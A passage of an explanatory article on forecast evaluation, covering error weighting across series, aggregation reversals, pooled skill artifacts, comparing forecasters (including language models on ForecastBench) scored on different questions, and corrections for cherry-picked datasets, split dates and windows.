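The main difficulty with the geometric mean is handling ratios of zero or infinity. One perfect forecast makes the mean zero, however bad the others are. Shchur and colleagues therefore replace ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. With 100 series, one perfect forecast then lowers the mean by 4.5%. A lower limit of 0.001 would make that 6.7%, so the tester should state the limits. *This Time is Different* (2025) uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every value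 before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. For series on which the seasonal naive forecast has zero error, it scores forecasts separately by plain MAE.

Even without zeros, one very low ratio can offset high ratios on several other series. A model with a ratio of 0.01 on one series can double the error on six others and still have a geometric mean below 1.

### How stable the rankings are

If a handful of series decide the result, another sample of similar series should produce a different ranking. Armstrong and Collopy tested this by ranking the M-competition's methods on five separate subsamples. Rankings by RMSE had an average correlation of 0.20 between subsamples. The average was 0.53 for rankings by the geometric mean of ratios to the naive forecast, and 0.70 for rankings by the share of series on which a method beat the naive forecast. For one-year-ahead forecasts, they calculated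 that the RMSE would need 170 series to be as reliable as the geometric mean was with 18.

The M5 competition of 2020 used scaled errors but weighted them by sales. Entrants forecast Walmart's sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store, and their totals at 11 higher levels. The organisers weighted the 12 levels equally and divided each level's weight among its series in proportion to their recent dollar sales. The grand total was a level of its own, so this single series had as much weight as all 30,490 series at the bottom level combined.

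Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the entries' rankings in each. For the best five entries, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29 with the official measure and 1.00 when every series had the same weight. For the best 50, it was 0.56 and 0.99. But equal weights give the higher-level totals almost no influence, and stability alone is little evidence that a measure is good, since ranking entries alphabetically would be perfectly stable. As a compromise, the researchers suggest the MAE in dollars, which is easy to interpret and had a correlation of 0.60 for the top five.

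The second-placed M5 entry resembles the model in the 100-product example. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, reports that it had a lower MSE than simple exponential smoothing, a standard weighted average of past values, on only 6.7% of series. The entry's forecasts were whole numbers. Rounding an expected demand of 0.3 units down to zero adds only 0.09 to the expected squared error, but an entry that does this on thousands of slow-selling products loses narrowly on nearly all of them. The share of series won exaggerates this weakness, which barely affected the official score.

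### When the total and its parts have different winners

A tester can also add up the series and score forecasts of the total. This is a different test, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model is 10 units too high for one customer and 10 too low for another, its error on the total is zero, but any weighted average of its absolute errors on the two customers is 10.

Islam and Mohammed measured how much this matters at Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. Their data cover the monthly spending of 5,779 customers from January 2021 to July 2026, of whom 1,887 had enough history to score. The company's own method takes spending in the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranked 2nd of 19 methods on forecasts of the market total up to six months ahead, and no method was significantly better. But it ranked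 23rd of 25 on individual customers, where 19 methods were significantly better.

Because the two tests also differed in their methods, origins and error measures, Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight origins. The company's method ranked 2nd on the total and 17th on customers. They also checked whether the reversal arose because the total gives large customers more weight. Weighting each customer by average spending moved the method only from 23rd to 20th of 25, so most of the reversal comes from errors cancelling in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level and the median customer by 32%, so last year's pattern predicts the total well but erratic customers poorly.

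They then sorted the customers by size, divided them into groups and forecast each group's total:

| Groups | Customers per group | Rank of 19 by median WAPE | Rank of 19 by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

The WAPE is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actual values. Most of the fall in rank comes with the first split, into groups of more than a thousand customers. The decline was more gradual when customers were assigned to groups at random, which spreads out the large customers. The ranks by WAPE were then 2nd, 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th.

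The method's rank on the total is less certain than its rank on customers. By RMSSE, it ranked first on the total in one check and fifth in the grouping experiment. The total is a single series, and its 22 monthly origins cover only about four separate six-month periods. When Islam and Mohammed redrew the sample of customers 2,000 times, the method ranked 23rd on customers in 1,992 of the draws. But the redraws kept the same dates, so they don't show how it would rank in other years.

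Islam and Mohammed's main data are private and come from a single company, their employer, so they ran the same test on two public datasets with simpler competing methods. On monthly M5 sales, a method of the same kind ranked 1st of 7 on the total and last on individual products in each store. After they added five foundation models, it ranked 2nd of 12 on the total and was still last on the individual series. The foundation models may have been trained on the M5 data, but the method ranked last on the individual series even without them in the comparison.

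The third dataset has 304 monthly series of visitor nights in Australia, by region and purpose of travel. These series are already fairly smooth, so less of their variation cancels out when they are added up. The method again fell from first of seven on the national total to last on the individual series, but only one of its six competitors was significantly better on the individual series, compared with all six on M5. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference, because on random sets of 304 M5 series, three to six competitors were still significantly better. The reversal therefore seems to depend on having erratic individual series and a smooth total. It also depends on the methods compared, since in the M5 competition itself the best entries had their largest advantage over the benchmarks on the totals.

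### Apparent skill from pooling different places

Pooling can also make forecasts appear skilful when they have no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where daily maximum temperatures vary randomly around +α on one and −α on the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts are random draws from each island's climate, so they contain no information about any particular day.

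With α = 1, the chance that the temperature exceeds zero is 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who knows only which island is which, and gives these same probabilities every day, has an expected squared error of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13. If the tester pools the islands, the event happens half the time overall, and a reference forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. The forecaster's skill score is then 47%, and it approaches 100% as the climates move further apart.

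The same thing happens with forecasts of the temperature itself. Forecasting each island's mean gives an MSE of 1, while forecasting the pooled mean gives 1 + α², so the skill score is 50% when α = 1. A reference calculated separately for each island would reduce both scores to zero.

In another simulation, Hamill and Juras gave one island useless forecasts and the other good ones. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correctly forecast events, adjusts for lucky hits, and gives 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The islands scored about 0 and 0.53, an average of 0.27, but the pooled score was 0.50 because the island with good forecasts also had far more events and supplied over 98% of the hits. If the useless forecasts had been for the island with more events, pooling would have lowered the score.

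Real rain forecasts show a similar effect. Over 25 winters in the United States, the pooled score for days with more than 5 mm of rain was about 0.415. When Hamill and Juras divided the country into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored the same forecasts within each group and averaged the results by area, the score was about 0.28.

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring places in groups with similar climates, or choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. Small groups make the scores noisier. If the tester also estimates each group's climate from the test data, the reference forecast is based on the same data used to score it, and the model's skill comes out too low. Whatever the method, a forecast of the local climate should score zero, and the tester can check this before scoring any model.

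### Scoring epidemics on a log scale

Errors in epidemic forecasts are usually much larger for a country with a thousand times as many cases as another, and at the peak of a wave. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) propose taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the observed counts before scoring.

If a country's weekly cases stay at 1,000, a forecast that they will double misses by 1,000 and a forecast that they will halve misses by only 500. Both have the same log error, which would be no different in a country with 100 cases. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r, the count after t weeks is y₀ exp(rt). With r̂ as the forecast growth rate, the log error is

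|ln(y₀ exp(r̂t)) − ln(y₀ exp(rt))| = t |r̂ − r|

so it measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth of the epidemic.

Bosse and colleagues scored seven models on both the original and log scales. The models forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. The error measure was a version of the absolute error for forecasts that give a range of values. On the original scale, errors on two-week case forecasts grew almost in proportion to the number of cases, so ten times as many cases meant about 7.5 times the error. Forecasts that overshot a peak therefore had a large influence on the averages. On the log scale, missing the start of a new wave counted for more.

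The models' ranking on any single forecast was mostly the same on both scales, but their ranking by average score changed considerably. The combined forecast recommended by the organisers came first on both scales. The comparison leaves out about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, along with a few extremely bad forecasts. Bosse and colleagues removed those forecasts to illustrate the effect of the log scale, and they advise against doing so in an ordinary evaluation.

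Zero has no logarithm, so the tester has to add a constant first. Bosse and colleagues added 1. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest locations had the most weight, while a very large constant nearly restored the original weighting. Taking the logarithm of the scores, instead of the data and forecasts, can reward overconfident forecasts.

### When large series should count more

All these corrections reduce the influence of large series, which is sometimes a mistake. Bosse and colleagues cite the argument that places with many cases deserve more weight because accuracy matters most there. Armstrong and Collopy recommend relative errors for comparing methods but concede that these measures are the least related to decisions. Cutting an error from 40 to 20 units improves a relative measure as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, but a company's losses depend on how many units it fails to sell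 or runs short of.

Suppose every unit of error in the 100-product example costs one dollar. The model's errors then cost 288 dollars a day and the naive forecast's cost 199, so the company should keep the naive forecast, as the pooled MAE indicates. If the cost instead rises with the square of each product's error, the model is cheaper (8,496 against 10,099), as the pooled RMSE indicates. A one-unit error rarely costs the same for different products, so the tester should convert the errors into money before adding them up.

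If the company needs only a forecast of total sales, which forecast is better depends on how the errors combine. When the errors average zero and are independent across products, the RMSE of the total is 92 for the model and 100 for the naive forecast. When they all go in the same direction every day, the RMSE is 288 for the model and 199 for the naive forecast. A tester can't distinguish these cases from any average of the individual errors, so they have to score the forecast of the total.

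### Choosing and reporting the level

The level should depend on who will use the forecast. A finance department that sets a budget needs the total, and a company choosing a default method for new customers needs an average with equal weights. Kolassa considers the individual product in each store most relevant for restocking, although better forecasts don't always change the order. If a shop has no stock and can order only in packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units both lead to one pack. At one European retailer, only 18% of 929 products could be ordered singly. When pack sizes restrict orders in this way, the cost of the resulting orders is a better measure than any average error.

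A company that needs forecasts of both the total and its parts should score both, and may end up using different methods for them. The tester should choose the level and the weights before seeing the results and state them in full, because "average RMSE" could mean several of the calculations above. A full description would be "geometric mean of RMSE ratios to the seasonal naive, over 1,200 product–store series with equal weights".

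Weighting every series equally still gives the most common kind of series the most influence on the average. Xue and colleagues sorted series into eight types by trend, seasonality and predictability, and found that 50.7% of the series in GIFT-Eval belong to a single type, with little trend or seasonality and a lot of noise. Averaging within each type first, then across types, gives every type the same influence. Reporting both averages shows whether the leading model depends on the mix of types.

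The tester should also report how much of the weight the largest series hold, and repeat the calculation without them. The effective number of series, 1/Σwᵢ², summarizes how concentrated the weights are, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. It is 100 when all 100 series have equal weight. In the 100-product example, the effective number for the pooled RMSE is 1.02. The model beats the naive forecast by 8% when the large product is included, but its error is twice the naive forecast's when that product is left out. Publishing the error for every series lets readers try other weights.

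Finally, every method in a scaled average needs the same denominator. Islam and Mohammed first divided a combined forecast's errors by the seasonal naive's MAE, but the individual methods' errors by its RMSE. The MAE is never larger than the RMSE, so the combination looked worse than the company's existing method. With the correct denominator, its error was 23.5% lower.

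## Comparing forecasters that were scored on different targets

In the tests described so far, every method forecast the same test points, which the tester chose, but in many public comparisons the forecasters choose their own targets. For example, research teams sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and each team chose which states and weeks to cover.

Tests of language models on questions about future events have gaps for a different reason. A new model can't forecast questions that closed before its release. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reuses old questions, but gives each model only those whose forecast date falls after its training data end, so models with different training cutoffs still answer different questions.

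### The Brier score

Most of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, and the forecaster gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The *Brier score* is the squared error of that probability, (p − o)², averaged over all questions, where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

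E[(p − o)²] = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected Brier score is the sum of two terms. One is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, which is zero when the forecast is correct. The other depends only on the question, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Someone who always gives the correct probability therefore still scores about five times worse, on average, on coin tosses. The RMSE has the same weakness, because it also depends on how unpredictable the target is.

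Question difficulty also affects which skills an average score rewards. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better.

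Now suppose two forecasters answer different questions, and a crowd of other people answers all of them:

| | A, easy questions | B, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Crowd's score on the same questions | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Forecaster minus crowd | +0.02 | −0.04 |

A's score is half of B's, so A looks twice as good. But A did worse than the crowd, and B did better.

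### A system that chose its questions

An early test of language models shows how much the choice of questions matters. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on GPT-4 that searched the news and answered questions from five forecasting platforms. Over the whole test, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179, while the platforms' combined human forecasts scored 0.149.

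They then had the system forecast only when the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, only on the first three of five forecast dates, and only when it had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met these conditions, the system scored 0.240, a third worse than before, but it now beat the crowd, which scored 0.247.

Halawi and colleagues were right to compare the system and the crowd on the same forecasts, but the system won only narrowly. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and neither the system nor the crowd did much better on these questions. Halawi and colleagues had properly used earlier questions to choose the three conditions, but most of the system's advantage didn't carry over to the test. When the crowd was uncertain, the system led by 0.047 on the earlier questions and by 0.002 in the test.

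Paleka and colleagues later found that a forecaster could answer some of the test's questions just by knowing how they were collected. The test used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A question like that can resolve so early only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset had this flaw. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model may have read the human forecasts it is compared with, in which case matching the crowd is weak evidence of skill. They suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, even if that means showing it the market price. They say they have no proof that such flaws inflated the published results.

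### Scoring only common targets

The simplest way to compare forecasters that were scored on different targets is to average each one's errors over only the targets that both predicted. This makes the difficulty the same for both, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

The forecasting platform Metaculus directly compares professional forecasters with AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's scale, a gap that chance could easily produce. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

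As more forecasters are compared, fewer targets have a forecast from all of them. If 28 models each skip a random tenth of the targets, only about 5% of the targets (0.9²⁸) have a forecast from every model. Even two forecasters can have no questions in common, as is the case with A and B.

Organisers can instead require nearly complete coverage and fill the gaps by a fixed rule, much as fev-bench has a rule for failed runs. *ForecastBench*, which tests language models on new questions every two weeks, requires answers to 95% of the questions and enters a forecast of 50% for the rest. A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so a model that averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips 5% gets 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.1075. This discourages skipping, but it also penalises a model whose answers are missing because of a technical fault.

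### Pairwise relative scores

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub needed a method that used all the available overlap. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks. The number of state-level forecasts per model ranged from 9,660 to 15,460. Their error measure was the weighted interval score, which penalises a forecast range for being wide and for missing the actual value. The calculation, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020) set out in a presentation, works with any error measure:

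1. For each pair of models i and j, find the targets that both forecast.
2. Divide i's average error on those targets by j's. Call this ratio θᵢⱼ.
3. Take the geometric mean of model i's ratios to all M models, including a ratio of 1 to itself: θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢₘ)^(1/M), with m = M.
4. Divide θᵢ by the same figure for a simple baseline, so that the baseline scores exactly 1.

Suppose models X and Y each skip one of three states:

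| Error | X | Y | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 3 | – | 2 |
| Medium state | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Large state | – | 80 | 100 |
| Plain average | 7.5 | 44 | 37.3 |
| Relative score | 1.23 | 0.81 | 1 |

X has by far the lowest plain average because it skipped the large state. The ratio of X to Y is 12/8 = 1.5, and the ratio of X to the baseline is 15/12 = 1.25, so X's geometric mean is (1 × 1.5 × 1.25)^(1/3) = 1.23. The ratio of Y to the baseline is 88/110 = 0.8, so Y's geometric mean is (0.67 × 1 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.81. The baseline's geometric mean is 1, so step 4 leaves these values unchanged, and X falls from first place to last.

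In the real comparison, an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts came first with a relative score of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline after the adjustment. The next two models scored 0.63 and 0.64, and 18 of the 28 models scored below 1. Cramer and colleagues' main table gives only adjusted scores, so it doesn't show how far the adjustment moved each model in the ranking. They checked that the rankings held up when they changed how many forecasts a model needed to qualify. Under the main rule, a model needed forecasts for at least 25 of 51 locations in at least 47 of the 79 weeks.

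The averages also excluded US territories. Many territories had few or no deaths in a typical week, so including them in raw averages would have favoured the models that covered them.

As a second check, they took each target and ranked only the models that had forecast it. The ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, although it ranked first less often than any other model.

Pairwise scores assume that the ratio of two models' errors is roughly the same on the targets they share as on those they don't. Suppose models S and F both have an error of 8 in calm weeks, when the baseline's is 10. In an equal number of surge weeks, F and the baseline both have an error of 100, and S submits nothing. S and F are equally accurate whenever both forecast, but the four steps give S a relative score of 0.86 and F one of 0.92. S scores better only because it skipped the surge weeks, when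 F did no better than the baseline.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of each question

Another repair estimates the difficulty of each question directly. ForecastBench does this for its *dataset questions*, which it generates from databases of economic figures, conflicts and the like. It treats each Brier score as the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question:

score of forecaster i on question q = aᵢ + d_q + noise

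The evaluator fits all the aᵢ and d_q together to minimize the squared noise, then subtracts d_q from every score and averages each forecaster's adjusted scores. A bad score on a question that everyone found hard then does little harm to a forecaster's average.

If the crowd's effect is set to zero in the example of A and B, the easy questions have a difficulty of 0.08 and the hard ones 0.24, so A's effect is +0.02 and B's is −0.04. B is therefore better than A by 0.06, although they share no questions. Without the crowd, A and B could not be compared, because A's score of 0.10 could come from good forecasting or from easy questions. The method can compare two forecasters only if a chain of shared questions connects them.

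ForecastBench also uses *market questions* from forecasting platforms. On its main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). The adjusted score is the forecaster's score minus the market's.

This adjustment matters for the benchmark's human reference group, 39 superforecasters, so called for their record in earlier tournaments. They scored 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026. The market price averages about 0.077 over the much larger pool of questions that the AI systems answered, so the superforecasters look worse than the market on raw scores. But on the superforecasters' own 57 questions the market scored 0.1003, which is 0.0173 worse than they did. Dominus also cites simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark,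 in which rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

The adjustment also reveals copying. Forecasters see a market price from ten days before the due date, and copying it earns a good raw score but an adjusted score close to zero. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. In Dominus's analysis, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price on the due date.

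### The latest ForecastBench results and their limits

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best language model. By July 2026, AI systems had likely caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The system's accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and on market questions it became the first named AI system to rank above them. Metaculus's summer result, which needs no difficulty adjustment, also showed no clear difference between the best humans and the best AI systems.

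ForecastBench compares the superforecasters with GPT-4.5 only indirectly, because they answered no questions in common. The superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, so the fit has to link the two through models that took part in between, and each link adds uncertainty. If there were four links, each with an independent standard error of 0.005, the combined standard error would be 0.01, half the gap reported in 2025.

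The models in the chain can also become less accurate as they age. If a model's training data end in 2024, they cover less and less of the background to new questions. The fit could attribute the model's growing errors to harder questions, which would make newer models look better than they are. ForecastBench limits this by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once their training data ended more than a year ago.

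Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are two years old and were collected only once, from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result of the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

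Subtracting the market's score is fair only if beating the market is equally hard on all questions. Dominus grouped the forecasts by how close the market price was to 50% and found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. The difference between the extreme groups was 0.035, more than half of B's 0.06 lead over A. Among the stronger forecasters, the difference was only 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by just 0.0006, because the mix happened to be fairly balanced.

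Readers also have to watch how the leaderboard displays the scores. It converts them to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

For market questions, C is the average difficulty of the current pool, and it rose as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' market index therefore fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 in August, so comparing it with the superforecasters' April index would wrongly put the superforecasters ahead.

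### Private knowledge and skipped questions

Suppose an employee takes a test of 500 questions and answers only ten questions about her company's plans, whose outcomes she already knows. She scores 0 on these and the crowd scores 0.24, where lower is better. Restricting the comparison to common targets doesn't help, because she still beats the crowd on all ten. Her pairwise ratios are zero, and adjusting for difficulty gives her a lead of 0.24 over the crowd. Her forecasts are better on those ten questions, but we can't tell from them how well she would forecast the other 490.

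If a crowd forecast exists for every question, the evaluator can enter it wherever a forecaster skipped. The employee's lead, averaged over all 500 questions, is then 10/500 × 0.24, or 0.0048. Likewise, Halawi and colleagues' system had a lead of 0.007 on 22% of forecasts, which becomes roughly 0.0015 over all of them. The averaged lead measures how much a forecaster adds to the crowd forecast, but it underrates a skilled forecaster who had time for only a few questions.

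Organisers should also record why each forecast is missing. Ma and colleagues log the questions that a model's training date rules out, and they keep unreadable answers separate from wrong ones. A forecast missing because of a release date is unlikely to depend on what information the model has about that question, but one the forecaster chose to skip may. Where forecasters can choose, organisers can have them commit to a whole category before seeing its questions. The employee would then have to forecast other companies' plans as well as her own company's.

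## Reporting the best of several possible results

A tester who runs the whole evaluation can try several subsets, periods, error measures or datasets and publish the result that looks best. Unlike a forecaster who skips hard questions, the tester is choosing among finished results rather than targets. Every number in the paper can be correct even if the model is no better than its rival.

Suppose the model and its rival are equally accurate overall, but the difference between their errors varies across test windows with a standard deviation of 5%. A tester who picks one window in advance is as likely to find a loss as a gain. A tester who scores ten independent windows and reports the best one will find a gain of about 7.7% on average.

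That figure comes from the expected largest value of N draws from a normal distribution, which is m_N standard deviations above the mean:

m_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of a single draw at x, Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 draws are all lower, and the factor N is there because any of the N draws could be the largest. For ten draws, m_N is 1.54, and 1.54 × 5% = 7.7%.

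Reporting the best of several significance tests misleads in the same way. If a model is no better than the benchmark, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Independent tries | Average gain of the best try | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
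| 2 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 20 | 9.3% | 64% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 99% |

The bias comes from keeping only the best of the ten windows, not from scoring all ten. If two models are equally accurate and the tester averages the results from all ten windows, the expected gain is zero and its standard deviation falls to 1.6%. But a model that is 3% worse than its rival will, on average, look 4.7% better in the best of ten windows.

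This selection can also happen across honest teams that each run only one test. If 20 teams each properly test a useless change at the 5% significance level, and only those with a significant result publish, there is a 64% chance that at least one false success is published.

### When the tries resemble one another

Most tries aren't independent. The MAE and the RMSE of the same forecasts usually agree on which model is better, and moving the start of a two-year test period by a month changes few of the scored points. Suppose each pair of results has correlation r. Each result is then the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and picking the best result can only exploit the second part. Its standard deviation is σ√(1 − r), so

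expected best gain = σ √(1 − r) × m_N

With a correlation of r = 0.5, the best of ten tries shows an average gain of 5.4% instead of 7.7%, and the chance of at least one false success is about 25% instead of 40%. With r = 0.9, the figures are 2.4% and 12%. Correlation reduces the problem considerably, but even at 0.9 the false-success rate is more than double the 5% that the tester would report.

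The choices also multiply, so four test periods, three error measures and two ways of averaging across series give 24 possible results. Switching the error measure adds little freedom to pick a flattering result if the measures nearly always agree, but switching to a different period or dataset adds much more.

### Choosing the datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can do. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 common datasets. Seven of the methods were classical, such as the seasonal naive forecast and exponential smoothing, and six were neural networks. They ranked the methods by sMAPE, a percentage error that divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the actual value:

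sMAPE = (100/n) Σ |ŷₜ − yₜ| / ((|ŷₜ| + |yₜ|)/2)

For each method, they then looked for the datasets that gave it the best rank. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three.

A tester could select as many as five datasets and still have Informer rank first overall, or as many as six for TCN, a convolutional network, although each model's rank on individual datasets ranged from first to last. Exponential smoothing and the neural network NHITS shared the best median rank over all the data. NHITS could also come first at every selection size, but a reader who saw only the selected results could not distinguish its lead from one that a tester had produced for TCN by choosing favorable datasets.

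Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, according to Roque and colleagues. This figure probably also reflects the number of methods that some selection of datasets could rank first, since a fall from seven methods to four would be 43%. Adding datasets helps less if they resemble one another. The 13 in this study come from only eight sources, because the monthly, quarterly and yearly series of one competition count as three datasets.

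The 46% is the share of methods that come first on at least one of the 715 sets of four that can be drawn from the 13 datasets. It isn't the chance that an arbitrary set of four gives the wrong winner, and it doesn't measure how many published papers picked their datasets to suit their model. Roque and colleagues define cherry-picking as "deliberate or random" selection of a few datasets that may not be representative, so their use of the term doesn't imply intent. Choosing the right four datasets can put any one of six methods first, but the other seven don't come first on any set of four.

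Testers can also choose which version of a rival model to run. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, compared networks that share all their parameters across series with versions that also learn a few parameters for each series. On electricity data, a plain Transformer with series-specific parameters had an MSE of 0.136. iTransformer scored 0.154 without such parameters and 0.139 with them, so the plain Transformer's error was 12% or 2% lower, depending on the version of iTransformer used. On road traffic data, iTransformer did better without them (0.409 against 0.435). A tester who chooses the version separately for each dataset, after seeing the test scores, is again reporting the best of several results.

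### Searching over the split date

Even with one model, one model to compare it with and one dataset, the tester has to choose the date that separates the training data from the test period. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect of trying many dates and reporting the most favourable one. They compared a simple model with the same model plus one useless predictor, refitting both as new data arrived. The test period always ran from the split date to the end of the data.

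A test at the 5% level should wrongly favour the larger model 5% of the time. When the researcher could pick any split between 10% and 90% of the way through the data, the rate rose to 15%, or 22% with five useless predictors. Picking the best of three independent tests would also give a rate of about 15%. Choosing among hundreds of possible split dates has no larger effect than this because neighbouring test periods share nearly all their data.

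Late splits, which leave short test periods, raise the false-positive rate the most. The rate exceeded 10% even when the search covered only split dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the data. Late splits also make a real improvement harder to detect, so Hansen and Timmermann's results support an early split and a long test period.

Their corrected test calculates a p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the extra predictors are useless) for every split date and takes the smallest. It then compares that value with the smallest p-values from simulations with useless predictors. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

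Hansen and Timmermann applied this correction to monthly returns on American shares from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, so a researcher who reported only that split could have called the result significant. After the correction, the p-value was above 10%. A second model, which used the dividend yield, had a smallest p-value below 0.1% and passed the corrected test. The correction can therefore separate a robust finding from one that depends on the split date.

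Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied a related choice, the number of past observations used to fit the model. In simulations with 200 observations, they tried every size from 30 to 170 and kept the most significant result. This raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 17.5% and 25%, depending on the kind of test. Trying only five spread-out sizes still raised it to between 13% and 14.5%.

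They propose two corrections. The first takes the largest test statistic over all sizes and compares it with a stricter threshold. For the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard comparison of two forecasts' errors, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.75 when the sizes range from 15% to 85% of the data. The second averages the statistic over all sizes, so one favourable size has little effect on the result.

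A corrected search can detect a useful predictor more often than a test based on a single fixed choice. In one of Rossi and Inoue's simulations, a predictor was useful only for the first 120 of 200 observations. A test that fitted the model to 120 observations at a time detected its usefulness in 33% of runs, while the corrected search detected it in 99.8%.

The same thing happened with real exchange rates. Rossi and Inoue tested whether a model using interest rates predicts the currencies of eight countries better than a random walk does. With the fixed window of 120 months from earlier work, the model was significantly better for two countries. The corrected search found an improvement for six, mostly with short windows, but the averaging test found an improvement only for Canada. The search shows that the model worked at some window size, but a forecaster would have had to know that size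 in advance to benefit.

### White's reality check

A different correction is needed when the tester has tried many models against one benchmark. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, uses "data snooping" for the repeated use of the same data to draw conclusions or select models. He considers it almost unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to analyse. His *reality check* asks how good the best of all the candidates would look if none of them were better than the benchmark. In outline, it works like this:

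1. For every model tried, calculate the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss at each test point, and average these differences. Record the largest average.
2. Build an artificial test period by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement. Use the same dates for every model, which preserves the correlation between models. The blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring errors.
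3. Average each model's differences over the artificial period and subtract its average from the real one. This removes any real advantage and leaves only chance variation.
4. Record the largest of the resulting values, and repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which the largest value is at least as high as the one from step 1.

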